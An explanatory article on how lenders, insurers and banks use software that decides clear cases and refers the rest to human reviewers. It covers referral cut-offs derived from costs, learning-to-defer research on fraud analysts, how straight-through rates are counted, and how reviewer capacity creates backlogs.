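# Automated decisions with human referral in lending, insurance and financial-crime alerts

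## How automated decisions with human referral work

Lenders, insurers and banks make more decisions about customers than their staff could review individually. Many let software decide the cases that look clear and send the rest to a person, such as an underwriter for a loan or insurance application, an adjuster for a claim, or an analyst for a sign of fraud or money laundering. The industry calls this a referral, and calls it straight-through processing when software handles the whole case. How well the arrangement works depends largely on which cases are referred and whether anyone later discovers the ones that were misrouted.

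The practice grew out of credit scoring, a statistical method that rates a borrower's risk relative to others with a single number. According to the Federal Reserve's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring* (2007), large retail stores and finance companies adopted it in the late 1950s, and most of the biggest US banks and card issuers used it by the end of the 1970s. Mortgage lending stayed largely manual until the 1990s. In 1993 Countrywide, a large lender, introduced a system with rules its builders had developed by watching expert underwriters work. Freddie Mac and Fannie Mae, the two government-sponsored companies that buy home loans from lenders, followed with Loan Prospector and Desktop Underwriter. *Technological Innovation in Mortgage Underwriting and the Growth in Credit, 1985–2015* (Foote, Loewenstein and Willen, 2019) reports that statistical predictions of default largely replaced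 human assessments of credit risk over the decade. By 2023 lenders used the two companies' systems for around two-thirds of new US mortgages, according to *Credit and Housing Price Effects of Automated Underwriting Adoption* (Johnson and Tzur-Ilan, 2025). The most recent development is the use of language-model agents, programs that read documents and draft text over several steps. Coverager, an insurance trade publication, describes a narrow use of this kind of software, in which a claims tool named Voltaire drafts a document and the insurer's staff review and approve it before anything reaches the customer.

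### A loan application

Suppose that someone applies online for a credit card. The software first checks the data: whether the form is complete, whether the name matches the address, whether the same person has already applied. Next come fixed eligibility rules, such as a minimum age or no recent bankruptcy. An application that passes both layers gets a score, which stands for the risk that the applicant will not repay. The lender has set cut-offs on that scale, say 700 for approval and 620 for refusal. An applicant at 740 then gets the card within seconds, and an applicant at 580 gets a refusal just as quickly. Someone at 660 falls into the referral band between the two cut-offs and joins a review queue, the last layer, where an underwriter reads the file. (The numbers are invented. Lenders choose theirs by weighing the revenue from extra approvals against the extra losses.)

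The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), a US bank supervisor, describes much the same arrangement in *Underwriting and Loan Approval Process* (2024), a chapter of its card-lending manual with text dating from 2007. A middling score can trigger a referral, but so can a mismatched address or a bankruptcy. Some lenders use two scores, typically one from the application and one from a credit bureau. According to the FDIC's *Scoring and Modeling* (2024), these lenders accept applicants who pass both cut-offs and reject those who fail both, while applicants who pass only one fall into a grey area.

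Under a rule that caps debt payments at 45 per cent of income, an applicant at 46 per cent fails, whatever else is in the file. The Federal Reserve compares such rules to hurdles, where a lender may reject an application at the first one it fails to clear without checking the rest. A score instead lets strength in one area make up for weakness in another. To build a simple scorecard, developers compare past borrowers who repaid with those who did not, and assign points to each answer accordingly. The points are then added up, so an applicant with 50 points for payment history and 20 for existing debts gets the same total as one with 30 and 40.

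Among early mortgage systems, Desktop Underwriter at first mostly encoded Fannie Mae's existing manual guidelines, while Loan Prospector applied statistical rules from the start. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan cite a 1996 account in which Loan Prospector accepted borrowers whose debt payments took as much as 72 per cent of their income. Comparing early adopters of the two systems within the same ZIP codes, they estimate that Loan Prospector raised lending at high multiples of income by about 10 per cent. Automation shortened the time from application to closing by only about four days. Lenders had mostly picked the system of the company they already sold loans to, so the difference in lending probably comes from the software, and more from its rules than its speed.

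An underwriter who reviews a referred application can use information the score leaves out, such as an explanation of a debt that followed an illness, and may spot an error in the credit report. A human decision that departs from the software's recommendation is called an override. The FDIC distinguishes low-side overrides, which approve applicants who score below the cut-off, from high-side overrides, which refuse applicants who score above it. It also classifies overrides by whether the reason was new information, a special policy or the underwriter's own judgement.

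Lenders usually refer applications with mid-range scores to people because the model's confidence is lowest there. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues, 2022) relays the objection that these cases may be just as hard for people, who might help more on cases where the model's confidence is higher but people are more accurate. However, an institution would need to know how its staff would have decided cases they never saw in order to sort cases that way.

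### A car-damage claim

A driver scrapes a bumper and reports it through the insurer's app. Insurers call this report the first notice of loss. According to *What is AI claims processing?*, a guide on the consumer site Insurance.com, software then commonly collects the details and photographs, identifies the visible damage and produces a first repair estimate. It checks that the claim is complete, screens it for fraud, works out whether the policy covers it, and chooses how to route it.

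For insurance claims, the cut-off may be an amount of money as well as a score. If an insurer lets software pay any claim under $2,500 that raises no suspicion, the software pays a claim estimated at $1,400 without an adjuster. An estimate of $2,500 or more, an injury or a high fraud score would send the same claim to an adjuster. Some insurers also let software deny claims, and a person reviews a claim only if it is complex or the customer appeals.

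Unlike a card application, an insurance claim requires the insurer to get an amount right as well as a yes or no. InsuranceNewsNet's *How AI improves interactions between insurers and auto body shops* notes that repair shop staff sometimes need to add photographs or details that the original submission missed. The first estimate may change as a result, so one that was too low can still be corrected.

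### A money-laundering alert

A financial-crime alert starts without an application, when monitoring software flags a transaction or customer as possibly suspicious. Suppose a customer deposits $3,000 in cash ten times over 15 days. US banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and criminals split deposits to stay under that threshold. A rule that checks only for single deposits above $10,000 would not raise an alert, but a rule that adds up cash deposits over 15 days would raise one for the $30,000 total. *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, published by the FFIEC, the council through which US bank supervisors agree on examination procedures, contrasts this kind of rule-based monitoring with adaptive systems that compare customers with their own past activity and with similar customers.

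Many alerts have innocent explanations, such as income from a market stall, an inheritance or a house sale. Some banks therefore use a second piece of software to score each alert, and they either close the lowest-scoring ones automatically or put them last in the queue. An analyst reviews the others, compares the activity with what the bank knows about the customer, and either closes the alert or recommends filing a suspicious activity report (SAR) with FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial-crime unit. A designated person or committee usually makes the final decision on whether to file.

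By law, the bank has 30 days to file a suspicious activity report, or 60 if it can identify no suspect. The FFIEC stresses that this period starts when a review finds the activity suspicious, not when the system raises an alert. An unread alert can therefore wait for some time before the period starts, although supervisors expect the review within a reasonable time.

### Counting the cases and the errors

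Suppose a lender receives 1,000 loan applications. A hundred fail the data checks and go to staff. The software scores the other 900, approving 600, refusing 150 and referring 150 to staff. The straight-through rate, the share of cases settled without a person, is then 75 per cent of all applications, or 83 per cent of those scored. A lender that counted only automatic approvals would report 60 per cent of all applications. A straight-through rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which decisions it counts and which applications it is a share of.

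Suppose a bank monitors 10,000 accounts, 50 of which belong to money launderers. Its software raises alerts on 200 accounts, including 20 of the launderers' accounts. If analysts file reports on only those 20, one alert in ten is productive. The other 180 alerts are false positives, which flag innocent activity. The 30 launderers' accounts without an alert are missed cases. In lending, the term "missed case" also covers a good applicant whom the lender wrongly refuses.

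Nine out of ten alerts were false even though the software flagged only 180 of 9,950 honest accounts, fewer than 2%. Launderers are so rare among customers that even a small error rate on honest accounts produces far more false alerts than true ones. A bank could reduce false alerts by raising its thresholds, and the proportion of productive alerts might well improve, but the software would probably miss some of the 20 launderers it caught, in addition to the 30 it already missed.

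A model is well calibrated if the risks it predicts match what happens. The FDIC explains that most scores by themselves do little more than rank people by risk, so the lender has to work out the default rate for each score. If a model gives 500 borrowers a 2 per cent chance of default each, about 10 should default. If 25 do, the true rate is 5 per cent and the model is badly calibrated, even if it still ranks the borrowers perfectly. A lender that meant to approve only borrowers with a risk below 3 per cent would have approved all 500. The same credit bureau score can also correspond to different odds of default at different banks, because their customers differ, and a score becomes less accurate as the economy changes.

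### Which mistakes come to light

Suppose that 18 of the 600 automatic approvals in the example end in default. The lender learns of every one, because the payments stop. A single default does not prove a mistake, since a lender that accepts a 3 per cent risk should expect some defaults, but a cluster of them just above the cut-off would suggest that the cut-off is too low. Now suppose that 100 of the 150 refused applicants would have repaid. The lender's records do not show this, because those people borrow elsewhere or go without. The lender could find out by lending to some refused applicants, but the FDIC considers that too costly merely to improve a model. Scorecard builders instead make assumptions about how refused applicants would have behaved, a practice known as reject inference.

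Wrongly closed alerts are even harder to find. A launderer has every reason to keep quiet, and there is no missed payment to reveal the mistake. Occasionally a grand jury subpoena prompts the bank to look at the customer again. Even an alert that leads to a report may show only that the bank was suspicious, because the bank need not confirm the underlying crime, which is law enforcement's job to investigate. Banks may also keep fewer records in future. *New SAR guidance*, by the accounting firm Wipfli, quotes supervisors' answers from October 2025 under which banks need not document a decision not to file a report, and notes that earlier enforcement actions had demanded such records.

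Claims and payments have the same imbalance. A driver will probably complain if a payout is too small, but not if it is too large. Leitão and colleagues point out that an online purchase can turn out to be fraudulent only if nobody declined it. Statisticians call this the problem of selective labels, because the decision determines whether anyone sees the outcome. When a lender raises its approval cut-off, its default rate usually falls. Managers may take that for an improvement, but no report shows the good applicants the lender turned away.

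### Automating approvals only, or refusals too

Some systems decide without a human only when the decision favours the customer. For most conventional mortgages, Loan Prospector returned either "accept" or "caution", and a loan marked "caution" could still qualify after manual underwriting. American Banker's *Underwriting Software Turning Small Lenders Into Bigger Competitors* reports that Freddie Mac said at the time that most applications passed and the rest went back to the lender for a closer look, with guidelines for improvement. Under Fannie Mae's *Comprehensive Risk Assessment* (2025), the lender still decides whether to approve or decline. Card issuers with an automatic refusal range and insurers whose software issues denials also automate decisions against the customer.

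In lending, an approvals-only design lets the software approve applications but not refuse them, so the mistakes it makes on its own are bad loans, which eventually show up as defaults. A good applicant with a poor score waits longer, but an underwriter may notice that the score is misleading. Automatic refusal saves underwriters from reviewing hopeless applications, which may be numerous. However, wrongful refusals don't show up later as defaults do, and nobody may look at the file unless the applicant objects.

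The two designs can work similarly in practice. In *Refer with Caution* (2015), Fannie Mae told lenders that a loan with that result was not eligible for sale as a Desktop Underwriter loan if the data were accurate, which gives a busy lender a reason to refuse it and move on. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan find that automation saved the most time on denied applications. This may be because some lenders treated the software's answer as final, but faster paperwork could also explain it.

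The reasoning is reversed in money-laundering monitoring, where the decision in the customer's favour is to close the alert, and a wrong closure is the mistake that stays hidden. A bank that automates closures but has an analyst decide on every report protects its customers from unfounded reports, but software then makes the decisions whose errors the bank is least likely to discover.

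## Setting the cut-offs for approval, referral and refusal

A lender that refers applicants with middling scores to an underwriter has to decide at which scores referral begins and ends. The right cut-offs depend on what a good loan earns, what a bad one loses, what a review costs, and how well the underwriter can tell good applicants from bad ones.

### Deriving the referral band from costs

Suppose a repaid loan earns the lender $600, a default loses $6,000 and a review costs $40. The underwriter stops 60 per cent of the loans that would default, but also wrongly refuses 10 per cent of the applicants who would repay. (The figures are invented, and a real lender would have to measure its underwriters' skill.)

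Let p be an applicant's probability of default. Automatic approval earns $600 if the applicant repays and loses $6,000 otherwise, so on average it is worth

600(1 − p) − 6,000p = 600 − 6,600p.

After a review, 90 per cent of the good applicants and 40 per cent of the bad ones get a loan, and the lender pays $40 either way. A review is therefore worth

0.9 × 600(1 − p) − 0.4 × 6,000p − 40 = 500 − 2,940p.

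Refusal is worth nothing.

| Probability of default | Approve | Review | Refuse | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $534 | $471 | $0 | Approve |
| 5% | $270 | $353 | $0 | Review |
| 10% | −$60 | $206 | $0 | Review |
| 15% | −$390 | $59 | $0 | Review |
| 20% | −$720 | −$88 | $0 | Refuse |

Approval and referral are worth the same when p is 100/3,660, or about 2.7 per cent. Referral and refusal are worth the same when p is 500/2,940, or about 17.0 per cent. The lender should refer applicants whose p is between those two values. With no underwriter, it would need only one cut-off, at 9.1 per cent, where approval stops being profitable. With an underwriter, the lender can be stricter about automatic approval and can lend to some people it would otherwise have refused.

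The referral band depends heavily on the underwriter's skill. If the underwriter stops only 15 per cent of bad loans, a review is worth 500 − 5,640p. Review is then better than approval only when p is above 10.4 per cent, and better than refusal only when p is below 8.9 per cent. No value of p meets both conditions, so the lender should refer nobody.

A lender can quickly check whether a referral band exists by looking at the single cut-off of 9.1 per cent, where expected earnings from good loans and expected losses from bad ones are both about $545 per applicant. The underwriter saves $545 times the share of bad loans stopped, and gives up $545 times the share of good applicants refused. To cover the $40 fee, the share of bad loans stopped has to exceed the share of good applicants refused by at least 7.3 percentage points. An underwriter who refuses 10 per cent of good applicants must stop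 more than 17.3 per cent of bad ones.

### When underwriters are short of time

If more applicants fall in the band than the underwriters can review, reviewing one means not reviewing another. Each review then effectively costs $40 plus the gain forgone from the review it displaces. If the total comes to $80, the band shrinks to between 3.8 and 15.6 per cent. Applicants near the edges drop out first, because a review adds least there.

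*Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (Wu, Kher and Smyth, 2026) proves a general version of this. When each decision-maker can take only a fixed share of the cases, the best policy subtracts a constant from each one's expected accuracy and gives the case to whoever has the highest result. Each constant is a "shadow price", the value of a little more of that decision-maker's capacity. The algorithm estimates these constants as cases arrive, raising the constant for anyone who has received more than their share. It learns each decision-maker's accuracy from immediate feedback, but a loan can take months to default.

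A reviewer's skill may also vary over a shift. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) criticises existing systems for keeping the same threshold whether the reviewer is fresh or tired. If a tired underwriter in the example stopped 40 per cent of bad loans instead of 60, the band would narrow to between 4.1 and 12.1 per cent.

### Why uncertainty alone is a poor reason to refer

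In 1970, C. K. Chow published the standard rule for when a classifier should decline to answer, and *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives its form for two classes. If a wrong answer costs 1 and handing the case over costs c, the classifier should hand over whenever the probability of a given class lies between c and 1 − c. With c at 0.2, it answers only when that probability is below 20 per cent or above 80 per cent. If c is above 0.5, it never declines.

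Chow's rule assigns the same cost to every referral, which makes sense if the reviewer is equally good at all cases. In the lending example, the referral band would run from 0.7 to 93 per cent with a perfect underwriter, but it stops at 17 per cent because the underwriter makes mistakes.

A predicted default risk of 50 per cent is as uncertain as a prediction can be, but the lender in the example should refuse that applicant without a review, because a review would lose $970 on average. The score also doesn't show whether an underwriter could do better than the model. Suppose two applicants both have a 10 per cent risk. One is self-employed and has sent in accounts that the model cannot read, and the underwriter stops 60 per cent of bad loans on such files. The other has a short credit history and nothing else to look at, and the underwriter stops only 15 per cent of bad loans on files like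 that. Reviewing the first applicant is worth $206 and reviewing the second loses $64, so the lender should refer the first and refuse the second.

*Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) gives the example of a model that is bad at recognising melanomas without pigment. If the doctor is even worse at it, the model should still decide.

In *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019) estimated how often doctors and an algorithm would each misdiagnose diabetic eye disease from each photograph of a patient's eye. They ranked the photographs by the difference and gave the algorithm those where its advantage was largest. Doctors alone made errors on about 5.5 per cent of cases and the algorithm alone on 4 per cent. Dividing the cases between them reduced errors to about 3.5 per cent. Some of that gain came from having more doctors look at each remaining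 photograph, so a lender that sent each referred file to one underwriter might gain less.

### Learning to defer

Madras and colleagues proposed training a model to make this choice itself, an approach they called learning to defer. For each training case, the model either predicts the answer or passes the case to a person. Training counts the model's error if it predicts, and the person's error plus an optional penalty for their time if it passes. The model therefore learns to pass cases where the person is likely to do better by enough to outweigh any penalty. They also proved that learning to defer reduces to Chow-style rejection when the person's expected loss is the same on every case.

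Leitão and colleagues object that the method needs human decisions even on cases that staff would not normally see, and that it ignores how many cases each analyst can handle. They also object that training the classifier and the referral rule together can leave the classifier poor at scoring the cases likely to be referred. Its scores for those cases are then of little use when analysts are away or want them as advice.

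Training can also fail by producing a system that refers every case to people. In a comparison of methods on images labelled by real people, *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) reports that one earlier method passed every image to them, so the system's accuracy of about 95 per cent came entirely from the people.

### A method that respects workloads

*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) describes DeCCaF, a method designed to meet these objections. Most of the researchers work at Feedzai, which sells fraud-detection software.

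The first step is to train a classifier that estimates the probability of fraud. It learns from the whole training set, including cases that analysts will probably handle, so it can still decide those cases if the analysts are absent.

A second model uses the details of a case and the analyst's identity to predict whether that analyst would be right about it. It can be trained on records with only one analyst's decision per case, which is what banks normally have. One model covers the whole team, so one analyst's past reviews can improve the estimates for another who has done few.

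Both models weight each training case by the cost of misclassifying it. If missing a fraud costs 20 times as much as refusing an honest customer, each fraud counts 20 times as much in training as each honest case.

The last step is to divide up a batch of cases, such as one day's alerts. Each case can be accepted automatically, refused automatically, or reviewed by one of the analysts. The models estimate the probability that each option leads to the right decision, and a solver searches for the combination with the highest total that keeps every analyst within quota. It considers the batch as a whole because the best analyst for one case may be more useful on another. Suppose Ana has a 95 per cent chance of being right about one alert and 90 per cent about another, while Ben's figures are 90 and 60, and each has time for one. Giving Ana the first alert and Ben the second produces a total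 of 155, while swapping them produces 180.

Alves and colleagues tested DeCCaF on synthetic applications to open a bank account, generated from anonymised real ones. About 1.1 per cent of the synthetic applications were fraudulent. An alert model flagged suspicious applications, and DeCCaF divided the alerts among the classifier and nine simulated analysts, each of which received about a tenth. The six scenarios differed in how many honest applications the alert model flagged and how much worse a missed fraud was than a wrongful refusal. Each scenario had its own team of analysts and 25 runs with different training histories and quotas.

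The table shows the average cost of mistakes per 100 alerts, counting each missed fraud as 1. The "earlier method" is a form of learning to defer that trains a separate model for each analyst.

| Honest applications flagged | Missed fraud costs, relative to a wrongful refusal | Classifier alone | Random assignment | Earlier method | DeCCaF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 88 times | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
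| 5% | 18 times | 4.58 | 4.0 | 3.63 | 3.4 |
| 5% | 3.5 times | 14.08 | 12.2 | 11.13 | 10.2 |
| 15% | 88 times | 1.07 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| 15% | 18 times | 4.01 | 3.5 | 3.55 | 3.19 |
| 15% | 3.5 times | 6.93 | 6.0 | 5.23 | 4.85 |

DeCCaF reduced the cost of mistakes by 8.4 per cent on average. It clearly beat the earlier method in five scenarios, but in the first row it did no better than assigning alerts at random. When a missed fraud cost 88 times as much as a wrongful refusal, the second model ranked the analysts' chances of being right less accurately than random ordering. DeCCaF still did well in the fourth row, possibly because the classifier's estimates were good enough to pick out the alerts it should keep.

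These results are more useful for deciding how to share alerts among analysts than for deciding where a bank should put its cut-offs. The classifier had to handle about a tenth of the alerts, but a bank could choose any share. The simulation also ensured that each analyst did better, on average, than refusing every flagged application, so it cannot show whether real analysts are worth their cost.

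### The FiFAR dataset and its simulated analysts

*FiFAR* (Alves, Sampaio and colleagues, 2023) describes a public dataset that the same research group had released earlier for testing such methods. The dataset combines the same kind of bank-account applications with the decisions of 50 simulated fraud analysts. Some analysts mostly follow the model's score, and others are more likely to wrongly refuse older customers. The dataset also limits how many cases each analyst can take, and its 300 test scenarios vary the batch size, the share of cases referred and the number of absent analysts.

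The simplest approach had the lowest cost in the main comparison. It refused the 5 per cent of applications with the highest scores, sent the next highest to randomly chosen analysts until the analysts' time ran out, and accepted the rest. Its cost was between 746 and 768 in all 16 settings, compared with 918 for the model alone and between 765 and 790 for two methods that tried to match cases to analysts. Alves and colleagues suggest that the training data contained too few frauds to estimate the analysts' errors well. One of the matching methods did have the lowest cost when every analyst on the team had simpler habits, such as following the score.

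FiFAR's main weakness is that its analysts' decisions are simulated. The researchers took the correct answer for each case and flipped it with a probability that a formula calculates from the application's details and the model's score. A method that predicts these errors well has recovered the formula, but real analysts may not follow anything like it, since they can, for example, phone the customer or ask a colleague. Alves and colleagues say that a working system would need data from real people. They used simulation because the only two suitable public datasets they found held 4,374 chest X-rays and 1,471 tweets, and neither concerned finance.

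A bank without good data on its analysts may therefore do better with plain score-based referral, despite the argument against relying on uncertainty. Uncertainty-based referral may also be safer when cases stop resembling the training data. Wundram and Baumgartner (2025) tested this on eye-disease data in *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?* and found uncertainty-based referral promising. In *Uncertainty-Aware Systems for Human-AI Collaboration*, Pearson, Alves and colleagues combine the two approaches by switching between referral policies according to how uncertain the models are. They report better results than existing methods in fraud detection.

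### Fixed rules that override the score

Many lenders refer any loan above a certain amount, whatever its score. The cost calculation partly supports this, because a review costs about the same for a large loan as for a small one. If the loan in the example were ten times as large and the review still cost $40, the band would widen to 1.7 to 18.2 per cent. If the loan were a tenth of the size, the band would disappear, and the lender should decide every application automatically.

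But the calculation does not support referring every large loan. Even when the review itself is free, the lender loses profit on good applicants whom the underwriter wrongly refuses. For the larger loan at a 1 per cent risk, approval is worth $5,340 and review $5,066, so each forced review loses $274. The rule pays only if such loans actually default more than 1.7 per cent of the time. That could well be true if the model learned mostly from small loans, or if fraudsters concentrate on large ones. A lender may also want the rule because it could not absorb a single very large loss.

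In *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, Deng (2026) measures the risk of automatically approving payments by value as well as by number, because even if very few frauds pass automatically, those few may account for much of the money.

Referrals triggered by amount limits also use up reviewers' time. If these referrals fill most of the day's review slots, each remaining slot becomes more valuable, and the lender has to narrow the referral band for all other applicants.

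### What miscalibration does to the band

The cut-offs of 2.7 and 17.0 per cent are correct only if the model's probabilities are accurate. Suppose true risk is twice what the model predicts. The lender then automatically approves applicants with a true risk of up to 5.5 per cent, and skipping the review at that limit costs $100 per applicant. It also refers applicants with a true risk of up to 34 per cent to underwriters, and reviewing an applicant at that limit loses $500 compared with refusal. To correct this, the lender would have to halve both cut-offs.

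If true risk is instead half the prediction, the lender refuses people with a true risk of 8.5 per cent, for whom a review would have been worth $250. The lender is unlikely to notice the error, because it cannot see whether the people it refused would have repaid.

*The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) reports a finding by Fumera and colleagues that Chow's rule performs poorly when the estimated probabilities are far from the true ones. However, a lender only needs to know which side of each cut-off an applicant falls on. Whether a refused applicant's risk is 40 or 60 per cent makes no difference to the decision, so the lender can concentrate on getting the probabilities right near the two cut-offs.

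Comparing predictions with actual defaults can mislead within the referral band. Of 100 referred applicants with a 10 per cent risk, the underwriter in the example approves 81 of the 90 who would repay and 4 of the 10 who would default. Only 4 of the 85 approved loans, or 4.7 per cent, default. A lender might conclude that the model overstates risk and raise the cut-off for automatic approval, even though the model was right and the underwriter had refused most of the applicants who would default.

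For fraud decisions, Deng proposes that analysts audit a random sample of cases, including automated ones, and that the bank automate only where the audits support it. Under the paper's formula, a bank needs about 300 audited cases with no fraud to be 95 per cent confident that the fraud rate among automatic approvals is below 1 per cent. The full method needs more cases because it tests many possible cut-offs at once. Deng also proves that a bank cannot establish today's risk from past audits without some assumption about how fast the risk changes. The bank must therefore choose an allowance for how much the fraud rate may have risen since the audits. If that allowance is 0.3 percentage points, the audits must show a rate below 0.7 per cent, which takes about 430 cases with no fraud.

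The method automated between 67 and 84 per cent of cases in simulated audits on three public financial-crime datasets, assuming that risk did not change. Analysts still reviewed between 24 and 46 per cent of cases, including audits of automated ones. The bank had to wait longer to automate if it audited too few cases, but auditing too many took more analyst time than the extra automation saved.

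## Straight-through targets, reviewer capacity and backlogs

Lenders and insurers benefit from a high straight-through rate because each case the software settles saves a reviewer's time. The rate also determines how many reviewers they need, and a fall of a few percentage points can create a backlog that takes a year to clear.

### Choosing what to count

The straight-through rate in the earlier example of 1,000 loan applications ranged from 60 to 83 per cent, depending on what the lender counted. Other choices can change the rate even more.

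A mortgage usually comes with conditions, such as proof of income or home insurance, that the borrower must meet before the lender pays out. If a file has ten conditions and software clears each one 95 per cent of the time, independently of the others, only about 60 per cent of files get through without a person. The lender could truthfully publish either 95 or 60 per cent. An insurer might count only small claims. If software settles 80 per cent of claims under $1,000 and no larger ones, and small claims are 40 per cent of the total, it settles only 32 per cent of all claims.

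A lender can also calculate its automation rate using only the loans it makes. Upstart (2026), which runs an online loan marketplace, reports in a quarterly filing that 91 per cent of its loans were fully automated in the six months to June 2026, down from 92 per cent a year earlier. It divides the number of loans that needed no human involvement on its side by the total number made, excluding draws on a revolving credit line. For personal loans, "fully automated" covers every step from the first rate request to payout. For car and home loans, it covers only the steps up to approval, partly because some jurisdictions require a person to act before the money is paid out.

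That figure excludes applicants who never got a loan. They are the majority, since only 19.7 per cent of rate inquiries became loans in the quarter to June 2026. Software probably turned many of the others away without any human work, but some may have given up while staff were checking their documents. For example, if a lender's software completes 700 loans and its staff review another 300 applications, of which 69 end in a loan, the automated share is 700 out of 769, or 91 per cent, although people handled 30 per cent of the files. Upstart plans to stop publishing its conversion rate in 2027, saying the rate no longer reflects how the business is doing. Outsiders will then find it harder to relate the automated share to the number of people who applied.

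An average can also hide large differences between products. Upstart fully automated just over a quarter of its home loans in the first three months of 2026, according to AllMind's transcript *UPST Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2026).

Lemonade, a US insurer, takes claims through a chatbot. According to its annual report for 2025, the bot was taking 96 per cent of first notices of loss without human help at the end of that year, but software handled only about 55 per cent of claims from start to finish. The bot assigns claims that it lacks authority to settle or that raise concerns to a member of staff, based on specialty, qualifications, workload and schedule.

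Software vendors also publish rates, usually to promote a product. In a press release, FICO (2026) reports that Compeer Financial, a US farm lender using its software, reached 95 per cent straight-through processing for loans under $500,000. FICO also reports nearly 70 per cent for larger loans, but the release describes these as "up to $2 million" in one place and between $1 million and $2 million in another. These figures don't give a rate for the whole business, which would depend on the mix of small and large loans. At those rates, a lender with 900 small loans averaging $100,000 and 100 large ones averaging $1.5 million would automate 92.5 per cent of its loans but only about 79 per cent of the money lent.

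### Accuracy, fairness and cost

A lender could reach a straight-through rate of 100 per cent by automatically approving everyone, so the rate doesn't measure whether the decisions are right. In its filing, Upstart forecasts that its personal loans made from April 2023 to March 2024, and in the last quarter of 2024, will earn less than their target returns. The economy may be partly to blame, but either way an investor would have to look at repayments to find out about the shortfall.

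The straight-through rate can also hide unequal treatment. If software refers 5 per cent of applicants in a group that makes up four-fifths of the total, and 20 per cent of everyone else, the overall straight-through rate is still 92 per cent.

Costs do not necessarily follow the automation rate either. Upstart spent $52.6 million on verifying borrowers and servicing loans in the quarter to June 2026, up from $39.3 million a year earlier. Spending per new loan fell from about $105 to $94, although the automated share also slipped by a percentage point. The comparison is rough because the spending includes work on older loans and the loan count includes draws on the credit line. Lemonade reports that its cost per pet claim, which appears to mean the cost of handling it, dropped from $65 to $14. It also warns investors that its algorithms could overpay claims, and if automated payouts were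 $51 too high on average, they would cancel the saving.

### How many reviewers a given rate requires

If a company has 10,000 cases a day and a straight-through rate of 92 per cent, staff must review the other 800. If one person can do 18 reviews a day, or one every 25 minutes in a day of seven and a half hours, the company needs 45 reviewers at work. It needs about 50 on the payroll if a tenth of them are on leave, ill or in training.

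If the straight-through rate for 10,000 cases falls from 92 to 88 per cent, referrals rise from 800 to 1,200, increasing the reviewers' work by half.

| Straight-through rate | Referrals a day | Reviewers needed | Cases left over each day with 46 reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 500 | 28 | 0 |
| 92% | 800 | 45 | 0 |
| 90% | 1,000 | 56 | 172 |
| 88% | 1,200 | 67 | 372 |

The company's 46 reviewers can do 828 reviews a day, so the backlog grows by 372 cases a day. After 20 working days, 7,440 cases are waiting, which is nine days' work for the whole team even if no new cases arrive. Suppose the company then repairs its software and the rate returns to 92 per cent. The team now has time for only 28 cases a day beyond the new arrivals, so clearing the backlog will take about 266 working days, or more than a year.

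Utilisation is the share of the team's capacity that incoming work takes up. At 800 referrals and 828 possible reviews, it is about 97 per cent. A backlog can still form at that level because referrals do not arrive evenly. If 700 come in on Monday and 900 on Tuesday, the team has nothing to do for part of Monday and still finishes Tuesday with 72 cases left over, because it cannot use Monday's spare hours to review Tuesday's referrals.

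Waiting times rise steeply as utilisation approaches 100 per cent. In the simplest queueing model, with one reviewer and cases arriving at random, the average time from arrival to decision is the average review time divided by one minus utilisation. If reviews average 25 minutes, a decision takes about two hours at 80 per cent utilisation, four at 90 per cent and more than eight at 95 per cent. Waits are much shorter for a team that shares one queue, because a case can go to whoever is free, but they also rise sharply near full utilisation.

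Under Little's law, which John Little proved in 1961, the average number of cases waiting equals the number arriving per day multiplied by the average wait in days, provided the queue is neither growing nor shrinking over time. If 800 cases arrive each day and 2,400 are usually waiting, the average wait is three days. To reduce the average wait to two days, a company must keep the queue to about 1,600 cases.

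The law does not apply while a queue keeps growing. Average waits for completed cases can then be misleading, because they leave out the cases still in the queue. A team that does the newest cases first could report an average wait of a few hours while thousands of older cases are still waiting.

### Harder cases in the queue

Better software tends to remove the easiest referrals first, so the ones that remain take longer on average. If half of the 800 daily referrals take 15 minutes and the other half take 35, the average is 25. Suppose an upgrade lets the software settle 300 of the easy ones, raising the straight-through rate to 95 per cent. The remaining 500 take 31 minutes on average, so each person can do only about 14 or 15 a day.

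A manager who still assumed 18 would plan for 28 reviewers, but the work requires 35. Referrals have fallen by 37.5 per cent, but the hours of work have fallen by only 22.5 per cent. The reviewers may also appear to have become slower and less accurate, when it is their cases that have become harder.

### How targets affect the cut-offs

When the straight-through rate has slipped to 88 per cent and 372 cases go unreviewed each day, a manager can hire 21 more reviewers or, more cheaply, lower the approval cut-off until the software approves another 372 applicants a day. Lowering the cut-off stops the queue growing and returns the straight-through rate to almost 92 per cent, but the software is no better at telling good applicants from bad ones.

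Narrowing the referral band is sometimes the right decision when review time is scarce, but it can be expensive. In the earlier lending example, reviewing an applicant with a 5 per cent risk of default was worth $83 more than approving the loan automatically, after the $40 cost of the review. Approving 372 such applicants a day without review would lose about $31,000 daily. The lender would save on staff immediately but might not see the defaults for months.

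A bank can reduce the work of money-laundering monitoring by closing more alerts automatically or by raising fewer. FinTech Global's *Prioritising AML alerts* notes that US supervisors expect banks to have enough staff for their alerts, rather than adjusting the number of investigations to suit their staff. U.S. Bank instead capped its alerts to suit its staff.

The pressure can be less direct. At Nationwide, a British building society, a customer with a declared income of £37,500 received two payments of £40,000 and one of £50,000 without triggering an alert. According to the FCA (2025), Britain's financial conduct regulator, Nationwide then considered lowering its alert thresholds but decided against it, partly because false positives would have risen significantly. It also reasoned that it had found no other major unknown risks and that a wider overhaul was already under way. Those reasons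 may have been sensible, but Nationwide could count the extra false alerts far more easily than the crimes that lower thresholds might have caught.

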